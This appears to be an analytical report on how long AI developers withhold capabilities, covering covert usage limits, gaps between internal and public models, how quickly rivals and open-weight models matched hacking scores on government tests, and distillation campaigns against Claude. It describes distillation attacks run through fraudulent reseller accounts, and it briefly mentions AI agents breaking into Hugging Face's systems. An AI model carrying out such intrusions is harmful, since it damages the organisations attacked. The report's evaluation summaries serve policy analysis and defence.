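Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the true share would be lower, but the 0.03% figure is still a poor measure of the effect on them.

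The safety reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that enforcing the ban through technical measures would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Critics saw the policy as Anthropic protecting its business. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science".

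Howard's objection is hard to answer. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI development, that danger also exists inside Anthropic, where Claude was leading a quarter of the research two months later. Anthropic could reply, as it argued when it rewrote its scaling policy in February, that if it held back alone, it would only let less careful developers take the lead. This position is coherent, but following it is also best for Anthropic's business, so outsiders cannot separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

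The secrecy was harder to defend than the limit itself. Hiding a block makes it harder to get around, but it also leaves honest researchers unable to trust a disappointing result. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible, though it kept the restriction on frontier AI development. It told Fortune that "we made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the limits.

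### How long models stay inside

| Model | First known date inside the company | First outside access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Trained in spring 2022 | Public launch, 14 March 2023 | About a year |
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | Public launch, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Approved partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
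| OpenAI's internal reasoning model | In use by 20 May 2026 | Not published | Unknown |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | In use by August 2026 | No sale planned | Still open |
| Anthropic's internal research model | In use by September 2026 | Not published | Unknown |

Ordinary customers could buy a model of this class, Fable 5, 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. That is about half the wait for GPT-4. But if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic made as much progress in those 105 days as it used to make in seven months. The gap in capability between the models available to staff and to customers may therefore not have narrowed.

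The table probably understates the gaps. A developer has little reason to announce when it began using a model it never sells, so the cases with the longest gaps are the least likely to have two public dates.

### Will developers stop selling their best models?

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that AI developers might keep their best models for their own use, depending on the competition. A company far ahead of its rivals should sell its model at a high price. If several companies have equally good models, the models earn little, and the companies should sell products built on them. A company with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in the article's view, may do best to keep its top model and build products that customers with older models cannot match. The public would still get some benefit from the model, but other software companies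 could not build on it.

Some uses of a model also lose their value when others have the same model. A firm can profit if its model finds a mispriced share, but the opportunity disappears once every trader has the model. A developer might earn more from trading with such a model than from selling access to it.

The main argument against developers keeping their best models to themselves is that they need the revenue from selling them. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who could leave quickly if a competitor sold something better. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Investors will not cover such bills forever. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic might raise another $250–500 billion, but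 is very unlikely to raise more than $1 trillion. Sam Altman has also rejected the idea of keeping the best models, telling an interviewer, "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

A complete halt to sales therefore seems unlikely while developers depend on customers for their research budgets. A longer delay for the very best model is easier to imagine, because a developer can keep selling the second best. The Financial Times reported in August that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. If most of that growth came from cheaper models, Anthropic could have kept its best one for its own researchers for a few more months without losing much revenue, provided that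 no rival was about to sell something better.

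## How long before someone else sells the same capability

A developer can withhold a capability for as long as it likes, but this affects customers and attackers only until they can get the same capability elsewhere.

| What the developer withheld | Model or capability | Start | End | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | Model | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | OpenAI completed its staged release, partly because others had published similar models |
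| Mythos-class model | Model | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days | Anthropic judged its filters strong enough |
| Searching for vulnerabilities with Fable | Capability | 9 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 84 days | Anthropic made its classifiers more accurate and forbade less |
| Developing exploits with Fable | Capability | 9 June 2026 | – | 174 days by 30 November | Still withheld from general users |
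| Professional biology research with Fable | Capability | 9 June 2026 | – | 174 days by 30 November | Still withheld from general users |

The length of the wait for hacking capabilities depends on the start date. Fable customers waited 84 days to search for vulnerabilities, but the public had been unable to use any Mythos-class model for this since 7 April, a wait of 147 days. Counted from 7 April, the public's wait for Mythos-class exploit development had reached 237 days by the end of November.

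Anthropic has since withheld another capability. On 8 December, it said it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

### How soon OpenAI caught up

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark was 2 December.

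OpenAI was much closer than that. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). GPT-5.5 went on general sale later in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested both models. The results below come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

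| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks (AISI) | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (CAISI) | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Second, harder simulated network (AISI) | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |
| Exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine (CAISI) | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The network results are for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI tested in April. In the Chrome test, ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable copy of the browser's JavaScript engine and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI switched off the developers' filters, so its scores measure the underlying models, and an ordinary customer would have got less help from either model.

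Within weeks, therefore, OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.5, that was about as good as Mythos Preview at self-contained puzzles but clearly worse at writing exploits and at long attacks. OpenAI then caught up on exploits with GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 37 days after it made its forecast. Martin reports that by early December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, had not managed.

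Anthropic's closest rival thus caught up sooner than Anthropic had forecast. It is too early to judge the forecast's claim about "many" companies, because the forecast period runs until June 2027. By 8 December, government tests had put at least two other companies, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, near this level.

OpenAI's progress affected Anthropic's sales more than it affected public safety. Anyone could buy access to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI offered its strongest hacking help only to approved defenders. An attacker who wanted a comparable model without filters had to wait for one with downloadable weights.

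### How far behind the downloadable models are

AISI measures the delay by finding the closed model that scored about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method in July to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

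Other estimates are similar, though they measure different things. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that covers several kinds of task. Epoch AI has since measured general ability with an index that combines many tests, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a similar index for hacking.

| Source of estimate | Ability | Period | Months behind closed models |
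|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Several kinds of task | 2024 | 5–22 |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | General | From January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | After the release of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the leader's. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, so the gap was probably larger just after their release.

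In July it looked as if Chinese developers might take a long time to match this jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results of British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The US models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete one simulated attack, but on an undefended network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

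Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did far better. Moonshot released it in October and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

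Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks again had no defenders. AISI's comparison also covers attacks on networks rather than exploit writing, which was the best reason for withholding Mythos Preview and the skill in which Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in July. K3.1 Pro has therefore matched part of what Anthropic withheld, but that may not be the hardest part to match.

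Even so, the delay was short. An unfiltered model with network-attack skills comparable to Mythos 5's was free to download within six months of Mythos 5's launch and eight months of the announcement of Mythos Preview. This fits AISI's view that the gap has "broadly held". Attackers still get better tools every few months when the gap is steady, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

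There is much less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models it tested, and in more detail, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. On a set of very difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a test based partly on international science olympiads, the scores were 74.5% and 83.0%. These results suggest that open-weight models know a great deal of science, but they don't show whether such a model could replace a specialist in designing a new pathogen, which is Anthropic's concern. OpenAI's Rosalind has matched Mythos 5 fairly closely on one biological task, but OpenAI also vets Rosalind's users.

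### The LLaMA leak

A restricted model can also leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the parameters to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the parameters on the forum 4chan. Anyone could then download them without applying, and Meta could not recall the copies.

Meta restricted who received LLaMA, but every approved researcher got a complete copy, so one careless or dishonest recipient could defeat the restriction. Partners in Project Glasswing use Mythos through Anthropic's servers and never hold the parameters. The outsiders who reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview could therefore use the model only until Anthropic cut them off. To leak it, they would have had to steal the parameters from Anthropic.

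In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, was an early, openly described case of distillation.

### How distillation shortens a lead

A company that wants to train a model to program needs difficult tasks, good answers to learn from, and a way to grade the model's attempts. Producing these takes experts' time or long experiments. A rival's stronger model can supply all three, so the company can skip much of the work that put the rival ahead.

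Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns of this kind against Claude. The company says the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a scoring guide. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on programming and the use of software tools.

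Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

The campaigns later grew. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and one campaign it attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges (summarised in ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*).

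Copying can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic made copying much harder for the first 63 days by limiting Mythos Preview to organisations it knew. After 9 June a distiller could buy Fable's answers, but the classifiers kept most working exploits out of them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot trained it partly on filtered answers, which would have contained few working exploits to learn from.

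It is hard to say how much the copying helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the central question. Anthropic's counts do not answer it, because they measure how much the laboratories collected, not how much their models improved. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges in the February report, or about 1%, so its exchanges probably explain little of its progress. Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate, because it supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China and argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive without copying.

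To defend itself, Anthropic looks for accounts that act together and for very repetitive requests on one subject. It has tightened checks on educational, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters used most, and it shares what it learns with other developers and cloud companies. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material without making them worse for customers.

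In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. At that rate, a campaign that would have collected 10 million answers would get between 100,000 and 1 million. If this result holds, Anthropic's future leads may last longer. But the methods came too late to protect data that distillers had already collected, and distillers can switch to another developer's model.

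### Did customers leave for less restricted models?

Clear cases are rare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face had reason to avoid a model that might refuse to analyse the attack, but it may also have wanted to keep its records on its own computers.

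The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code at detecting a common website flaw that lets users open other people's records. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that open-weight models still lacked Mythos' most important abilities. Companies like Semgrep can therefore move some work to an unrestricted model, even if it doesn't fully replace Mythos.

Price differences make it harder to tell whether customers switch models because of refusals. AISI spent $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. A customer who switched to GLM-5.2 for these tasks would have saved about 60% even if Claude had never refused anything.

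The best-documented move away from Anthropic's top model in 2026 was to Astra, whose hacking capabilities OpenAI also restricted. Customers' complaints suggest that Anthropic lost some business because of its filters, but there is little sign that many customers left to find a model without them.

### Are a few months worth having?

One argument against withholding a capability is that it achieves nothing once others offer the same thing. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that even small open models could partly do the work of finding flaws, so for that capability the argument was fairly strong from the start. Anthropic largely accepted the argument in September.

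For exploits and complete attacks, the argument was weak until November. OpenAI had comparable capabilities earlier but kept them from the public, so attackers could not switch to its models. K3.1 Pro changed this for attacks on small, undefended networks. A filter on a model no better than Mythos 5 now does little to stop anyone who can run K3.1 Pro from carrying out such attacks. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models, and filters on those still deny attackers capabilities they cannot download. The same is true of the work on breaking encryption that Anthropic blocked in December, at least until another developer's model finds the same weaknesses.

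The counterargument is that the delay gives defenders a head start. *Quick thoughts about Mythos* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected serious harm if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in February. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time".

How long defenders had before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters depended on who they were. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview for about seven months, long enough to find, report and fix many serious flaws. Defenders whom OpenAI had verified could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for about six months. Businesses that relied on Fable could not use it to search for vulnerabilities until 1 September, which left them two or three months.

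That is very little time to get a flaw fixed in software that somebody else maintains. If the business had found a flaw on 1 September and reported it the same day, the usual 90-day period for fixing it would have ended on 30 November, when K3.1 Pro was already free to download. Anthropic could have given such customers up to 84 more days by allowing searches for vulnerabilities from the start. Other public models could already find many of the same flaws, so the block probably delayed these defenders more than it delayed attackers.
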